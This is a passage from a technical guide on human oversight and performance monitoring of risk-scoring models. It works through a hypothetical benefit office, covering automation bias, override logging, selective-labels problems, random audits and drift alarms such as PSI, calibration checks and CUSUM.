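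That last comparison covers only 48 decisions, and the physicians judged the citations themselves, so part of the difference may reflect harder questions. It is still a reason to be careful with explanations. If the benefit office displays "income doubled in March" beside a flag, that true statement may persuade an investigator to pursue a claim that checking the pay dates would have cleared.

Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues (2026), in *Stuck on Suggestions*, asked 28 pathology experts to estimate the percentage of tumour cells in 20 images, first alone and then, after a two-week break, with AI estimates. In about 7% of cases, the experts gave up a correct judgement for an incorrect AI estimate. Time pressure did not make this more frequent, but it made the resulting errors larger. More experienced participants relied on the AI less.

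*Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making* (Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues, 2024) reports a larger experiment in which participants mostly relied on AI advice too little. The 1,411 participants were personnel and banking professionals in Italy and Germany, paid according to how well their chosen applicants performed. Some received advice from a "fair" model that ignored gender and nationality, some from a model that used both, and the rest received no advice. Even when the advice clearly favoured one applicant, participants chose that person only about 55% of the time, although most would have earned more by always following the advice. They followed the fair model no more often than the discriminatory one, and departed from the advice partly to suit their own preferences.

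It is unclear how strong these effects are in an ordinary office. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) counted nine studies that found automation bias and four that did not. Five of the nine used online crowd workers who had no stake in the task. The evidence of bias was much weaker or absent when experts did something close to their real job. Staff may also respond to a score without simply following or ignoring it. *Algorithms, Incentives, and Effort Adjustment* (Arni and Körtner, 2026) reports a field experiment at public employment agencies in which predictions of how long people would stay unemployed changed caseworkers' efforts, but not in the way the agencies had intended.

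### Whether human oversight protects anyone

*The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms* (Green, 2021) surveys 41 laws, guidelines and other policy documents. Twenty restrict decisions made "solely" by machine, 14 stress that officials keep their discretion, and seven demand "meaningful" human involvement without defining it. Green argues that most evidence shows people cannot do what these policies require. People misjudge when an algorithm is wrong, and explanations can increase their trust in bad advice. American judges often overrode recommendations to release defendants, and were often harsher on Black defendants than on white defendants with the same risk score. Oversight is also awkward because agencies usually adopt an algorithm that predicts better than their staff, and then ask the same staff to check its predictions.

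Green also makes the more troubling claim that oversight policies legitimise faulty systems. If an official has to sign off each decision, an agency can use a tool that it would otherwise have had to repair or abandon, and the official takes the blame when something goes wrong. After Detroit police arrested a man on a false facial-recognition match, their chief blamed "sloppy" investigative work, although the chief had also admitted that the system was wrong 96% of the time. Green proposes that, before using an algorithm, agencies justify it in writing, with evidence that their planned oversight works, and obtain public approval.

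Much of this is persuasive, but the argument about the awkward task is strongest where the reviewer and the algorithm have the same information. An investigator with a payslip the model hasn't seen can correct it without being a better forecaster. Green also concedes that better-designed oversight might help, and that how much it would help is an open empirical question.

Grimon and Mills provide the best evidence that it can help. In their trial of 4,681 cases, teams of about five child-protection workers met each weekday morning to decide which reported families to investigate. They could consult the risk score described above for some families, chosen at random. Children in those families had 21% fewer hospital admissions for injuries, though the overall investigation rate did not change. The teams did not simply investigate the families with the highest scores. Notes of their discussions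 suggest that seeing the score drew their attention to information it did not include, such as changes in the family's circumstances.

The trial compared workers' decisions with and without a score. The algorithm never decided alone, so the trial doesn't directly show that workers corrected its mistakes. Grimon and Mills estimate that the teams did better than the algorithm would have done alone, but that estimate rests on modelling and goes against the general pattern. In *Doing AI*, Meyer (2024) calls it a fairly consistent finding that a person with a decision aid does no better than the better of the two alone. In Gosciak's study, caseworkers did worse than their best chatbots.

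*Keeping an Eye on AI* sets out what the people in charge of oversight need. Gaube and colleagues count oversight as effective only if it makes harm less likely or less severe. Overseers must have the relevant information, notice it and interpret it correctly. They must also be able to intervene, which takes authority, skill, willingness and an intervention that is practical in the time available. At the benefit office, this translates into fairly mundane arrangements:

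- the payslips open on the same screen as the score;
- training uses the office's own past errors, such as the four-weekly wages;
- an officer can close a flag without asking a supervisor;
- the daily quota leaves time to read the file, and nobody earns a better appraisal by agreeing faster.

The framework comes from an expert seminar. Gaube and colleagues tried its template on four examples but did not measure whether it reduced errors. Using it on a hiring example, they found a risk that two overseers would each leave responsibility to the other. Gaube and colleagues share Green's worry that badly designed oversight creates an illusion of control, so the two positions are closer than they first appear. Human review is worth having when the reviewer has independent information and the office measures the effect of the review, but it does not justify keeping a model that the office already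 knows to be faulty.

### Recording an override

An office needs a strict definition of an override before it can count overrides. Suppose the benefit office adds a step in which an officer may close a flag before an investigation opens, or send an unflagged claim for investigation. Either action is an override because the officer departs from the system's output. An investigation that finds nothing wrong is an outcome, not an override. If the office counted these outcomes as overrides, it would report that staff overrode 76% of flags when they had followed every one.

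For each reviewed claim, the office should add the officer's decision, the reason and the supporting document to the log entry. Recording the reason under one of a few fixed categories lets the office count how often each occurs, and a line of free text preserves the detail.

| Reason | Example | Follow-up |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Information the model lacked | A letter explains a one-off back payment | Analyst counts how often this recurs |
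| Wrong input | A clerk typed 21,000 instead of 2,100 | Data team corrects the entry and looks for others |
| Outside the intended use | The benefit is newer than the model | Manager removes such claims from screening |
| Correct input, wrong reading | Two four-weekly wages fall in one month | Provider diagnoses the model |
| Different judgement of the same facts | The officer considers the risk low | A second officer reviews the claim |

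The last category deserves the most suspicion, because an officer's own preferences would show up there. Officers also choose what to write as their reason, so the analyst should read some of the files to see whether they contain evidence for it.

Many offices would ask for a reason, and perhaps a supervisor's signature, only when an officer overrides the system, which makes agreeing easier. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* cites a randomised experiment with 2,784 people, who were less likely to correct wrong AI suggestions when doing so took extra effort. Asking for a short reason for every decision, whether or not the officer agrees with the system, is fairer and lets the analyst compare reasons across decisions.

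### What a 2% override rate means

If officers close 100 of the year's 5,000 flags, the 2% override rate could mean that nearly all the flags deserve investigation, or that the officers barely check them. Green notes that some official guidance treats very frequent agreement as a sign that decisions are effectively automated. But a minimum override rate would be a mistake, because officers could meet it by closing flags at random.

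In hindsight, about 600 flags in this example concern correct claims from four-weekly earners. Checking the pay dates would have cleared most of them, so attentive officers would have closed roughly 12% of flags. An office that has not yet discovered the pay-cycle fault has two other ways to work out that figure.

The first is blind second review. The office mixes a sample of 200 flags that officers let through with 200 unflagged claims and gives them to other officers, who see neither the score nor the first decision. Without the unflagged claims, the second officers would know that the model had flagged everything in the pile. If they would close 26 of the 200 flags, or 13% (95% confidence interval about 9% to 18%), that suggests the first officers are letting too much through. The investigations, which go ahead anyway, then show who was right. The office should also have two of the second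 officers judge some of the same claims separately, because if they disagree with each other 10% of the time, a 13% difference from the first officers is unremarkable. In Rosbach's experiment, which had a related design, the same experts judged each image on their own before they saw the AI's estimate.

Blind review cannot detect a fault that every officer overlooks, so the office also needs to plant invented claims with known answers in the ordinary queue. Some carry a wrong flag that the attached documents disprove, and others carry a correct flag, to identify officers who override by reflex. Gosciak's prewritten suggestions worked in much the same way and revealed errors that a count of agreements would have hidden. If officers catch 17 of 20 wrong flags, a 2% override rate is probably good news. If they catch only five, the same rate is not good news even if the model is currently accurate,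 because they would not notice if it got worse.

Planted cases have to look real, but they should not be able to trigger an actual letter or payment. The office should tell staff that it uses planted cases, and it should exclude those cases from its performance figures and training data. When results are poor, it should first check whether workload or screen design is the cause, because officers who fear punishment will soon learn to recognise test cases.

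### Why overrides are not training labels

Angelova, Dobbie and Yang's *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion* gives a strong reason not to record a claim as correct, and train the next version of the model on it, just because an officer closed the flag. In their study of judges who could override an algorithm's bail recommendations, 90% performed worse than the algorithm when they did so, and most of their overrides were no better than random. The other 10% beat the algorithm on both accuracy and fairness.

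If the benefit office's officers pick the 100 flags they close at random, about 24 will involve real overpayments. If these are labelled as correct claims, the next model would learn to overlook similar ones. Selective errors are worse than random ones because, if officers tend to close flags on people who resemble themselves, the new model may learn that preference and apply it to 100,000 claims a year.

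The office should treat an override as a lead and take its labels from investigations. It could investigate a random 50 of the 100 closed flags. If only two are overpayments, the officers clearly knew something, since 50 ordinary flags would include about 12. The analyst can then look for what they knew and ask the provider whether the model could use it. If 12 are overpayments, the overrides carried no information, and the office should reconsider the step or the training. Comparing individual officers would be interesting, given the judges' results, but with ten officers making ten overrides each, a meaningful ranking would take several years.

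### Records and tests

An outside reviewer can start by asking three officers what a score of 0.74 means. If they say "74%", the office has not taught them how to interpret the system's scores. The reviewer should then watch officers at work on an ordinary day, note how long they spend on each claim and whether they open the documents, and compare that with the written procedure.

The files should include:

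- the table of past results by score, with the date of its last update;
- reasons for a random sample of agreements as well as overrides;
- the results of the latest blind second review and planted cases, including the counts;
- the outcomes of investigated overrides, sorted by reason;
- at least one change to the model, the threshold, the form or the training that began with an override.

The reviewer should also check how the provider labelled the claims in the current training set. Any claim labelled correct only because an officer closed the flag should be removed from the set until somebody has investigated it.

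## Measuring errors when outcomes are late or missing

The benefit office can calculate its model's precision from its investigations, but not its recall, because nobody checks the 95,000 unflagged claims. Lenders, courts and hospitals have similar gaps in their outcome data. Sometimes the outcome is only late, as when a borrower defaults in the third year of a loan. Sometimes it already exists but nobody has looked for it, as with an overpayment on an unflagged claim. When a lender refuses an applicant, there is no outcome to record because there is no loan to repay.

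### Late outcomes and early substitutes

Late outcomes distort any figure calculated too soon. Suppose the office flags 400 claims in January. By the end of March, investigators have closed 250 of them and found 35 overpayments, a precision of 14%. By August they have closed all 400 and found a total of 96, or 24%. The March figure was too low because claims with a simple explanation close first. New loans, by contrast, look safer than they are because borrowers have had little time to default. The analyst should group cases by the month of the decision, compare the groups after equal waiting times, and state how many cases are still open.

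If the wait for an outcome is too long, an early proxy can stand in for it. A lender might count missed payments in the first three months instead of defaults within three years, after testing the proxy on old loans. Suppose 100 of 1,000 past borrowers missed an early payment and 40 of them later defaulted, as did 30 of the other 900. The proxy would have caught 40 of the 70 defaults, with 60 false alarms. That is accurate enough to detect an unusually bad month of lending, but not to label individual borrowers. The proxy can also stop predicting defaults if the lender changes its terms. For example, a three-month payment holiday would eliminate early missed payments without preventing later defaults.

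Some organisations use the error rate from similar cases when they have no measurement of their own. For benefits it has never measured, DWP typically assumes the error rate of a similar benefit, according to the National Audit Office. Because DWP sampled benefits that make up 91% of its spending in 2025–26, a wrong assumption would barely affect the national total, but it could badly misstate the error rate for the benefit concerned.

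### The selective labels problem

Lakkaraju, Kleinberg and colleagues (2017), in *The Selective Labels Problem*, describe data in which earlier decisions determine which outcomes are observed. If a judge detains a defendant, the court doesn't learn whether that person would have skipped a hearing. *Learning with Selectively Labeled Data from Multiple Decision-makers* (2023) formalizes this problem. Each case has a true outcome Y\*, and the decision D depends on recorded features X and on features U that the decision-maker saw but nobody recorded. The data contain Y\* if D = 1 and a blank if D = 0.

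The model's scores can cause this selection. In *Performative Prediction with Selective Labels* (2026), as in the benefit office, the decision-maker sees an outcome only if the model's score reaches the threshold, so the labelled cases are not a random sample. In *Beyond the Training Distribution*, Ulichney and Coston (2026), citing later work by Kleinberg and colleagues, call the result selection bias and warn that performance on the labelled cases can be misleading.

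In *Advancing evaluation of AI systems when humans make the decisions*, D'Amour (2025) recalls encountering the problem of missing outcomes while advising a microlending company. If an officer approved a loan that the model would have refused, the repayment record showed which decision was right. Loans that the officer refused had no repayment record, so the company couldn't check whether the model would have been right to approve them.

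The missing records leave a range of possible default rates. Suppose 1,000 people apply for loans and officers refuse 300, including 100 whom a new model would have approved. The officers and the model both approve another 600, and 30 of those default. Nobody knows how many of the 100 would have defaulted, so between 30 and 130 of the model's 700 borrowers would have done so, a rate of 4% to 19%. The bank can narrow that range only with new data or an extra assumption.

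### Checking unflagged claims at random

For its unflagged claims, the benefit office can simply look. Suppose it picks 1,000 at random, investigates each as thoroughly as a flagged claim and finds 8 overpayments. That is a rate of 0.8%, which scales up to 760 missed overpayments among 95,000 claims. With only 8 finds, chance matters a great deal. The 95% interval is about 0.35% to 1.57%, or roughly 330 to 1,490 missed claims. (This is the exact binomial interval. The usual shortcut of plus or minus 1.96 standard errors gives 0.25% to 1.35% and is unreliable for so few finds.)

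The office catches 1,200 overpayments, so its recall is between 45% and 78%. If it had set a minimum recall of 50%, it could not tell whether it had met that minimum. The table shows how much more checks would narrow the range if the rate stayed at 0.8%.

| Claims checked | Overpaid | Missed claims (95% interval) | Recall |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1,000 | 8 | 330 to 1,490 | 45% to 78% |
| 4,000 | 32 | 520 to 1,070 | 53% to 70% |
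| 10,000 | 80 | 600 to 950 | 56% to 67% |

Halving the width of the interval takes about four times as many checks. A thousand checks would add a fifth to the investigators' workload, and 10,000 would triple it. If the office can't hire anyone, it could make time by investigating fewer of the flags scoring between 0.7 and 0.8, of which only 6% are right. Dropping 1,000 of those investigations would miss about 60 overpayments, and the audit would find 8. The office would therefore find about 52 fewer overpayments a year, which seems worth it to learn whether it misses 300 or 1,500.

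Staff cuts put such checks at risk. FedScoop reports that officials at the US tax agency, the IRS, warned government auditors that a smaller enforcement staff would conduct fewer audits and so collect less data for training the agency's models.

Small groups need their own samples. About 3,400 of the unflagged claims come from four-weekly earners, so a random thousand would include about 36 of them. If none of the 36 involved an overpayment, the group's true rate could still be as high as about 10%. Precision depends mainly on the number of cases checked, much less on the size of the population. DWP's *Fraud and error in the benefit system, Financial Year Ending (FYE) 2025* estimated national rates from about 12,900 claims, 0.05% of the total. The office would therefore need to check nearly 1,000 claims from four-weekly earners to estimate their rate as precisely as the overall one. In DWP's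 fairness analysis of its advances model, claimants aged 66 and over made up 0.1% of the cases, so a random thousand would include about one.

DWP uses its random control group partly to monitor false negatives. It combines low-risk advance requests "in equal proportions" with high-risk ones, and finds fraud 2.9 times as often among the model's referrals as in this combined sample. "In equal proportions" presumably means the same fraction of each group, since a half-and-half sample could not normally yield a ratio above 2. If the sample represents all requests, the model's recall is the ratio multiplied by the share of requests it flags. For the benefit office, that is 12 × 5% = 60%. Outsiders cannot calculate recall for DWP's model because DWP withholds information about the scale on which it uses the model.

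The department may not know the answer precisely either. Its most senior official concedes in a letter to MPs, *DWP Public Accounts Committee Hearing* (Schofield, 2025), that it has no formal random enquiry programme to measure the share of advance requests that are fraudulent. The department infers from wider statistics that such fraud came to between £0 and £60 million in 2024–25. The model directly saved less than £5 million over three years. On those figures, the model could be stopping nearly all the fraud that reaches it, or less than 3% by value.

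### Making random exceptions

A lender can't audit refused applicants this way, because there is no loan to examine. *Decision-Making Under Selective Labels* (Wei, 2021) notes that the most common practice is to update a model only on accepted people, which can lead to worse decisions. The alternative is to accept a few people who would otherwise be refused and learn from their outcomes.

Suppose a bank would normally refuse 10,000 applicants a year, but lends to 200 of them chosen at random, and 30 default. The estimated default rate among applicants it would refuse is about 15%, with a 95% interval of roughly 10% to 21%. If the bank loses £3,000 on each default, the experiment costs £90,000 minus the interest from the 170 who repay. The bank now knows that most of the applicants it refuses would have repaid, but whether it should lend to more of them depends on its margins.

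A bank that approves some applicants below its threshold to see whether they repay has to choose them at random. If loan officers choose, they will pick the most promising applicants. Giving these borrowers extra help will also make repayment look better than it would be under an ordinary loan. The bank can reduce its losses by drawing only from applicants just below the threshold, but it will then learn nothing about those further below.

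### Comparing lenient and strict decision-makers

Lakkaraju and colleagues propose a method called contraction, which needs no new exceptions because some officials are already more lenient than others. Suppose a bank assigns 1,000 applications at random to each of two officers. The strict officer approves 700, and 60 of those borrowers default. The lenient officer approves 900. The bank knows the outcomes for all 900, so an analyst can remove the 200 borrowers the model rates riskiest and count the defaults among the rest. If 40 of the remaining 700 defaulted, the model appears to do better than the strict officer at the same approval rate.

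The comparison fails if officers choose their own cases or specialise. It is also unreliable if the model would have approved many of the 100 people whom the lenient officer refused, and it cannot be used to evaluate approval rates above 90%.

Strictness can also be misleading. *Symmetry, presumptions, and the judges design* describes three hypothetical judges who each decide 1,000 negligence cases. The strictest finds 590 people liable, 20 of them wrongly. The most lenient finds 510 liable, 180 of them wrongly. The strictest judge is more accurate, so a researcher who assumed that this judge applied a lower bar to everyone could misjudge the effects of being found liable.

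A randomised trial gives firmer results. D'Amour explains a method by Ben-Michael and colleagues that compares officials working with and without AI advice. Suppose two groups of loan officers each receive 1,000 randomly assigned applications. Officers without advice refuse 300 people, and 70 of those they approve default. Officers with advice refuse 250, and 75 default. Because the applications were assigned at random, both groups should have received about the same number of would-be defaulters. The advised officers approved 5 more of them, so they refused about 5 fewer. Since they refused 50 fewer people in total, they must have refused about 45 fewer who would have repaid.

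The bank learns how the two groups differ, but not how many good applicants either group refused. It has to assume that repayment depends only on whether someone gets the loan, not on how the officer reached the decision or on other people's loans. Chance could easily produce a gap of this size, so a real trial would need to be larger.

### Weighting the cases that somebody observed

Weighting lets each observed case represent similar unobserved ones. Suppose the benefit office expects many missed overpayments just below its threshold. It checks 500 of the 5,000 claims scoring between 0.6 and 0.7, and 500 of the 90,000 scoring lower. Each checked claim near the threshold then represents 10 claims, and each lower-scoring one represents 180. If investigators find 20 overpayments near the threshold and 3 among the lower-scoring claims, the estimated total is 20 × 10 + 3 × 180 = 740. One more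 overpayment in the lower-scoring group would raise the estimate to 920, so large weights can make it unstable.

Here the office knows the weights because it chose the samples, but an analyst working with past decisions has to estimate them. If doctors tested half of the older patients with some symptom, each tested patient would count twice. According to Ulichney and Coston, this requires that testing be unrelated to the true condition among patients with the same records, and that every kind of patient had some chance of a test.

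Doctors break the first condition whenever they order a test because a patient looks ill in a way that nobody records. The untested patients are then healthier than their records suggest, and weighting overstates how many are ill. *Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels* (2026) finds that the data may support only a range of answers when decision-makers saw more than the records contain.

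A fixed threshold breaks the other condition. If the benefit office never investigates claims below 0.7, no weighting can make its flagged claims represent them. De-Arteaga, Dubrawski and Chouldechova (*Learning under selective labels in the presence of expert consistency*, 2018) similarly warn that standard corrections often fail even when the records are complete. They suggest using experts' decisions in place of missing outcomes where experts consistently agree. *Leveraging Expert Consistency to Improve Algorithmic Decision Support* (2021) reports that this approach did best in all but one scenario in simulations modelled on a child-abuse hotline. The approach is still risky because experts can all make the same mistake.

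### Estimating performance without outcomes

If the benefit office wants a performance figure before any investigation has finished, it could estimate precision from its table of past results by score. In a typical batch of 400 flags, 120 score between 0.7 and 0.8, 120 between 0.8 and 0.9, and 160 above 0.9. In the past, 6%, 11% and 47% of flags in these ranges turned out to be overpayments. At those rates, the batch would contain about 96 overpayments, which is a precision of 24%.

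Now suppose several large employers switch to four-weekly pay and the model wrongly flags 100 more people, all with scores above 0.9. The same calculation now estimates 143 overpayments among 500 flags, or 29%. The true number is still 96, so precision has fallen to 19% while the estimate has risen. *Counterfactual Model Testing Under Distribution Shift* (2026) notes that such methods usually assume the relation between features and outcomes stays the same even if the mix of cases changes. The change in pay cycles violates this assumption because a doubled monthly income no longer predicts an overpayment as well as it did.

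Ulichney and Coston tested estimates of this kind on US intensive-care records. They trained a model at one hospital and estimated its error at three others with different patients, without using outcomes from those three. They simulated the outcomes so that they could compare each estimate with the true error. Their method, which corrects for both different patients and selective testing, had the least bias, while methods that corrected for only one of these could give misleading estimates. Every method became increasingly biased in further simulations where they changed the relation between features and outcomes, or let an unrecorded factor influence both testing and outcomes. Nobody can check for either problem using the available data alone.

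The researchers also compared the methods on real laboratory results. For one heart marker, the simpler methods gave much lower error estimates at two hospitals than their own method did. Because doctors had not tested every patient, the researchers could not establish which estimate was right.

Even a few real outcomes can greatly improve an estimate. *Prediction-Powered Risk Monitoring of Deployed Models for Detecting Harmful Distribution Shifts* (2026) combines model-generated labels for many cases with true labels for a small number. In the pay-cycle example, the office might investigate 100 of the 500 flags at random and find 19 overpayments where the score table predicted 29, so it would subtract ten percentage points from its estimate. An estimate made without outcomes is useful for deciding where to look first, but the office shouldn't report it as measured performance.

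### The ethics of random checks and approvals

An audit that finds 8 overpayments in 1,000 claims also puts 992 people with correct claims through an investigation that nothing in their files justified. But the office learns about errors it could not otherwise measure, and the burden falls evenly, whereas targeted checks burden some groups more than others. The National Audit Office's *DWP begins to make headway tackling benefit fraud and error* notes that the older claimants and non-UK nationals whom the advances model over-referred were also more likely to have to provide extra evidence.

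The office should use records it already holds before asking for documents, keep paying during the check, and tell claimants that it chose them at random. According to DWP's *Fraud and error in the benefit system*, when claimants do not supply the requested evidence and their claim ends, the department assumes fraud, then looks for new evidence after four months. Someone who was ill when the letter came could lose their income because of a random check, so the office should phone or visit people who do not reply before stopping their payments.

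Random approvals can harm the people who receive them, since a default leaves a borrower with debts and a damaged credit record. Lenders can limit that harm by keeping the loans small and choosing applicants near the approval threshold. If a wrong exception could get someone killed, as when a child-protection agency ignores a serious report, the agency should accept a less precise estimate rather than make exceptions at random. Randomly refusing good applicants is not justified, because it reveals nothing about repayment. Someone outside the project should approve any lottery and set the sample size at which it ends.

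### Findings are not the truth

All these methods rely on someone establishing the facts of a case, and investigators make mistakes. Even a low error rate matters in a random audit. If investigators wrongly record an overpayment in 0.5% of correct claims, they will produce about five false findings per thousand claims. Only three of the eight overpayments might then be real, and the estimate of missed claims would fall from 760 to 285. The office should give all eight a blind second review, along with a sample of the remaining claims in case the first investigator missed other overpayments.

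Missing replies can matter even more. Suppose 50 of the 1,000 claimants never answer, and the 8 overpayments are all among the 950 who do. The estimate of missed overpayments across the caseload is then 760 if all 50 were paid correctly and 5,510 if all 50 were overpaid. The office should publish both figures, or at least the number of people who did not reply.

Labels also depend on definitions. DWP's fairness assessment counts a referral as correct if an employee refused the advance, so its measure of correct referrals is a refusal rate. DWP's *Background information and methodology note* explains that its fraud statistics need only sufficient evidence or suspicion of intent, whereas a prosecution needs proof beyond reasonable doubt, so the statistics can count a claim as fraud even if fraud could not be proved in court. The National Audit Office also disputes some of DWP's labels. When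 a claimant misdeclares income from another benefit, DWP sometimes records a claimant error even though its own records already show that income, which the auditor would call an official error.

A second officer who reviews a decision will miss the error if both officers follow the same faulty rule. Beyond the Vote (2026), summarising a report by Parliament's Public Accounts Committee, describes flawed guidance on averaging earnings that led DWP to wrongly record about 26,000 carers as overpaid over ten years. An office should therefore have someone check a few findings each year against the law instead of the office's internal guidance.

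The case file should call the result a "finding" and record its date, the evidence, the standard of proof, the version of the guidance and whether an appeal is pending. It should record "no overpayment found" separately from "not investigated". If a finding is later reversed, the old entry should stay visible beside the new one, so that analysts can correct any estimates and training data that used the original finding.

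Expert guesses about outcomes also need to be kept separate from observed outcomes. *Learning Under Treatment-Induced Label Indeterminacy with Expert Annotations of Counterfactual Outcomes* (2026) studies cardiac-arrest patients, including some whose recovery outcome can never be observed. Experts guessed what would have happened to those patients, and the paper evaluates the model on these guesses separately from the cases with known outcomes.

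### Records and tests

A reviewer should ask for the office's recall, its interval and the source of the number of missed cases. If that number comes only from investigations of flagged claims, the office has not measured recall. The files should also contain:

- the list from which the office drew its audit sample, the method of drawing it and each claim's chance of selection;
- the result for every selected claim, including those with no reply;
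- the sample size and interval for each group that the office reports on;
- the latest comparison of each early proxy with the final outcome;
- past estimates made without outcomes, beside the results that investigators later established.

The reviewer should recalculate one published estimate from these files. Incomplete records can make that impossible, especially if software helped choose the sample. FedScoop's *IRS dinged by GAO for subpar documentation of AI audit models* describes a US tax audit programme that had not finished documenting the models it used to select cases. Without the selection probabilities, nobody can work out how many other cases each audited case represents.

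## Detecting a decline in performance

The benefit office's system had 24% precision and 60% recall in the year the office measured them. Either could fall later if the claimants, the law or a data supplier changes. But with only about 417 flags a month, precision will also vary by a couple of points by chance, so the office needs a rule for when to investigate a bad month.

### Kinds of drift

Sometimes only the mix of cases changes. If the office takes over a district with many self-employed people, it will receive more claims from them, but a claim with the same details will be as likely to be overpaid as before.

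The frequency of outcomes can also change. Suppose overpayments of every kind become half as common after the office starts sending reminders to report new income. The model still catches 60% of overpaid claims and wrongly flags 3.9% of correct ones, but its precision falls from 24% to 13.5% because the overpayment rate has dropped from 2% to 1%.

The relation between inputs and outcomes can change, so that the same details imply a different outcome. For example, if the government lets claimants earn more before their benefit shrinks, some claims that would previously have been overpaid are now correct, even though the forms and scores look the same as before.

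A faulty data feed alters the data the system receives, even though nothing about the claimants has changed. A payroll supplier might start sending wages in pence instead of pounds, or a blank field might arrive as a zero.

Medical AI tools may also degrade because of changes in clinical operations, data acquisition, patient population or IT infrastructure. Healthcare IT News' *HHS to fund AI-enabled medical device maintenance tools* describes PRECISE-AI, a US research programme on this problem.

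### Comparing new cases with old ones

The quickest checks compare this month's inputs or scores with the baseline, because they don't have to wait for outcomes. Banks commonly use the population stability index (PSI). An analyst sorts cases into groups, such as score bands, and calculates

PSI = Σ (qᵢ − pᵢ) × ln(qᵢ / pᵢ)

where pᵢ is group i's share of cases at baseline and qᵢ is its share now. Take the earlier example of the large employers that switch to four-weekly pay, which adds 100 wrong flags a month with scores above 0.9. If those people would previously have scored below 0.6, the calculation is:

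| Score | Baseline share | Share now | Contribution to PSI |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Below 0.6 | 90.0% | 88.8% | 0.0002 |
| 0.6 to 0.7 | 5.0% | 5.0% | 0 |
| 0.7 to 0.8 | 1.5% | 1.5% | 0 |
| 0.8 to 0.9 | 1.5% | 1.5% | 0 |
| 0.9 to 1.0 | 2.0% | 3.2% | 0.0056 |

The total PSI is about 0.006. By the usual rule of thumb, a PSI below 0.10 means little change and one above 0.25 means action is needed, so the office, following this rule, would do nothing while its precision fell from 24% to 19%.

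Yurdakul and Naranjo, in *Statistical properties of the population stability index*, object that banks use these limits without considering how often they cause false alarms or miss real changes. According to *A critical review of existing and new population stability testing procedures* (2023), the right limit depends on the number of cases and groups. If nothing has changed, PSI divided by (1/n + 1/m) roughly follows a chi-square distribution, where n and m are the numbers of new and baseline cases. With 8,333 claims this month, 100,000 at baseline and five groups, PSI would exceed 0.0012 by chance in only one month in twenty, so a PSI of 0.006 is strong evidence of a change. In an office with 100 claims a month in ten equal groups, PSI would exceed 0.10 by chance in about a third of months.

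*An Information-Theoretic Framework for Credit Risk Modeling* (2025) warns that one sparse group can dominate the population stability index and trigger false alarms. If a group grows from 0.1% of claims to 4%, it alone adds 0.039 × ln(40) = 0.14 to the index, even if the rest of the claims look the same as before. If a group is empty, the index becomes infinite.

A two-sample test estimates how often two samples from the same population would differ this much by chance. For scores, a common choice is the Kolmogorov–Smirnov test, which uses the largest gap between the two cumulative distributions:

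D = max |F_now(s) − F_baseline(s)|

F(s) is the share of claims scoring s or less. At the usual 5% level, the gap must exceed about 1.36 × √(1/n + 1/m), which is 1.55 percentage points here. The pay-cycle change moves only 1.2% of claims, so this test would usually miss it. A chi-square test on the five bands would detect it easily, because it gives a statistic of about 54, above the critical value of 9.5. The choice of test matters because only claims with the top 5% of scores are flagged.

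With enough cases, however, these tests detect changes too small to matter. In a system that receives a million cases a month, an increase in a score band from 2.00% to 2.05% of cases would be statistically significant. The analyst should therefore also set a minimum size of change worth investigating.

### Changed inputs and changed errors

Suppose a publicity campaign raises pensioners' share of claims from 10% to 30%. The PSI for age is now 0.27, above the action limit, but the model's error rates won't change if it is as accurate for pensioners as for everyone else.

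The new earnings rule has the opposite effect. Claimants fill in the same forms, the model gives the same scores and PSI stays near zero. But if 17 of the 100 overpaid claims that the model flags each month no longer count as overpaid under the rule, precision falls from 24% to 20%. Input tests can find data faults early, but they cannot detect this fall, so the office needs outcomes to know whether errors have increased.

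### Calibration checks

A calibration check compares the number of outcomes expected from the scores with the number that occurred. The office expects about 100 overpayments among a month's 417 flags, based on its table of past results by score. If investigators find 83, the observed-to-expected ratio is 0.83.

The analyst should also calculate the ratio for each score band, since a shortfall in one band can offset an excess in another. After the pay-cycle change, the overall ratio is 0.68. The two lower bands still have ratios of about 1, while the top band's ratio is 0.63, so the problem must be in claims that score above 0.9.

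A model can still rank cases well when its probabilities are wrong. *New clinical prediction model for early recognition of sepsis* describes a model to help family doctors recognise sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. On 440 patients from a Dutch teaching hospital, two versions had observed-to-expected ratios of 1.4 and 1.5, so 40% to 50% more patients had sepsis than predicted. Yet the area under the curve (AUC) was 0.80 to 0.84. The AUC is the chance that a patient with sepsis scores higher than a patient without it, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. Checking only the AUC would have missed that the model underestimated the risk.

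Calibration checks need outcomes, and bands with few cases give erratic ratios.

### Setting an alarm

A control chart plots a measure over time, with limits that chance will rarely cross. For precision p and n flags a month, the usual lower limit is

p − 3 × √(p(1 − p) / n)

For the benefit office, the limit is 24% − 3 × 2.09% = 17.7%. If precision does not change, a monthly figure will fall below the limit about once in 60 years.

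The limit works much less well when precision does fall. Suppose the new earnings rule cuts true precision to 20%. The monthly figures will then scatter around 20%, and only about 12% of them will be below the 17.7% limit. On average, the office will wait about eight months for an alarm (1 / 0.12), plus the time investigators take to close their cases. The chance of no alarm for a whole year is roughly one in five. In eight months, the office will have opened about 130 more investigations into correct claims than it would have at the old precision.

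A cumulative sum chart, or CUSUM, is quicker because it adds up small shortfalls over several months instead of judging each month separately. To detect a fall from 24% to 20%, the analyst takes the midpoint, 22%, and updates a running total every month:

Sₜ = max(0, Sₜ₋₁ + 22 − xₜ)

where xₜ is that month's precision in per cent. A month below 22% raises the total and a month above lowers it, but never below zero, so a good year cannot hide a later decline. Suppose the alarm limit is 5.5 and three months have precisions of 21%, 19% and 20%. The total goes from 1 to 4 to 6, and the alarm comes in the third month, although no single month was anywhere near 17.7%.

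The table compares four possible alarms. The averages are approximate and assume 417 flags every month.

| Alarm | Average time to detect a fall to 20% | Average time between false alarms |
| --- | --- | --- |
| One month below 17.7% (three standard errors) | 8 months | 60 years |
| One month below 19.8% (two standard errors) | 2.2 months | 4 years |
| CUSUM above 5.5 | 3.4 months | 60 years |
| CUSUM above 3 | 2.2 months | 6 years |

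The CUSUM with a limit of 5.5 more than halves the delay without adding false alarms. Lowering the limit to 3 shortens the delay by about another month but produces a false alarm every six years. The lower limit is the better choice for the office's main measure, because a false alarm takes up a few days of an analyst's time, while each month of delay means about 17 more people are wrongly investigated.

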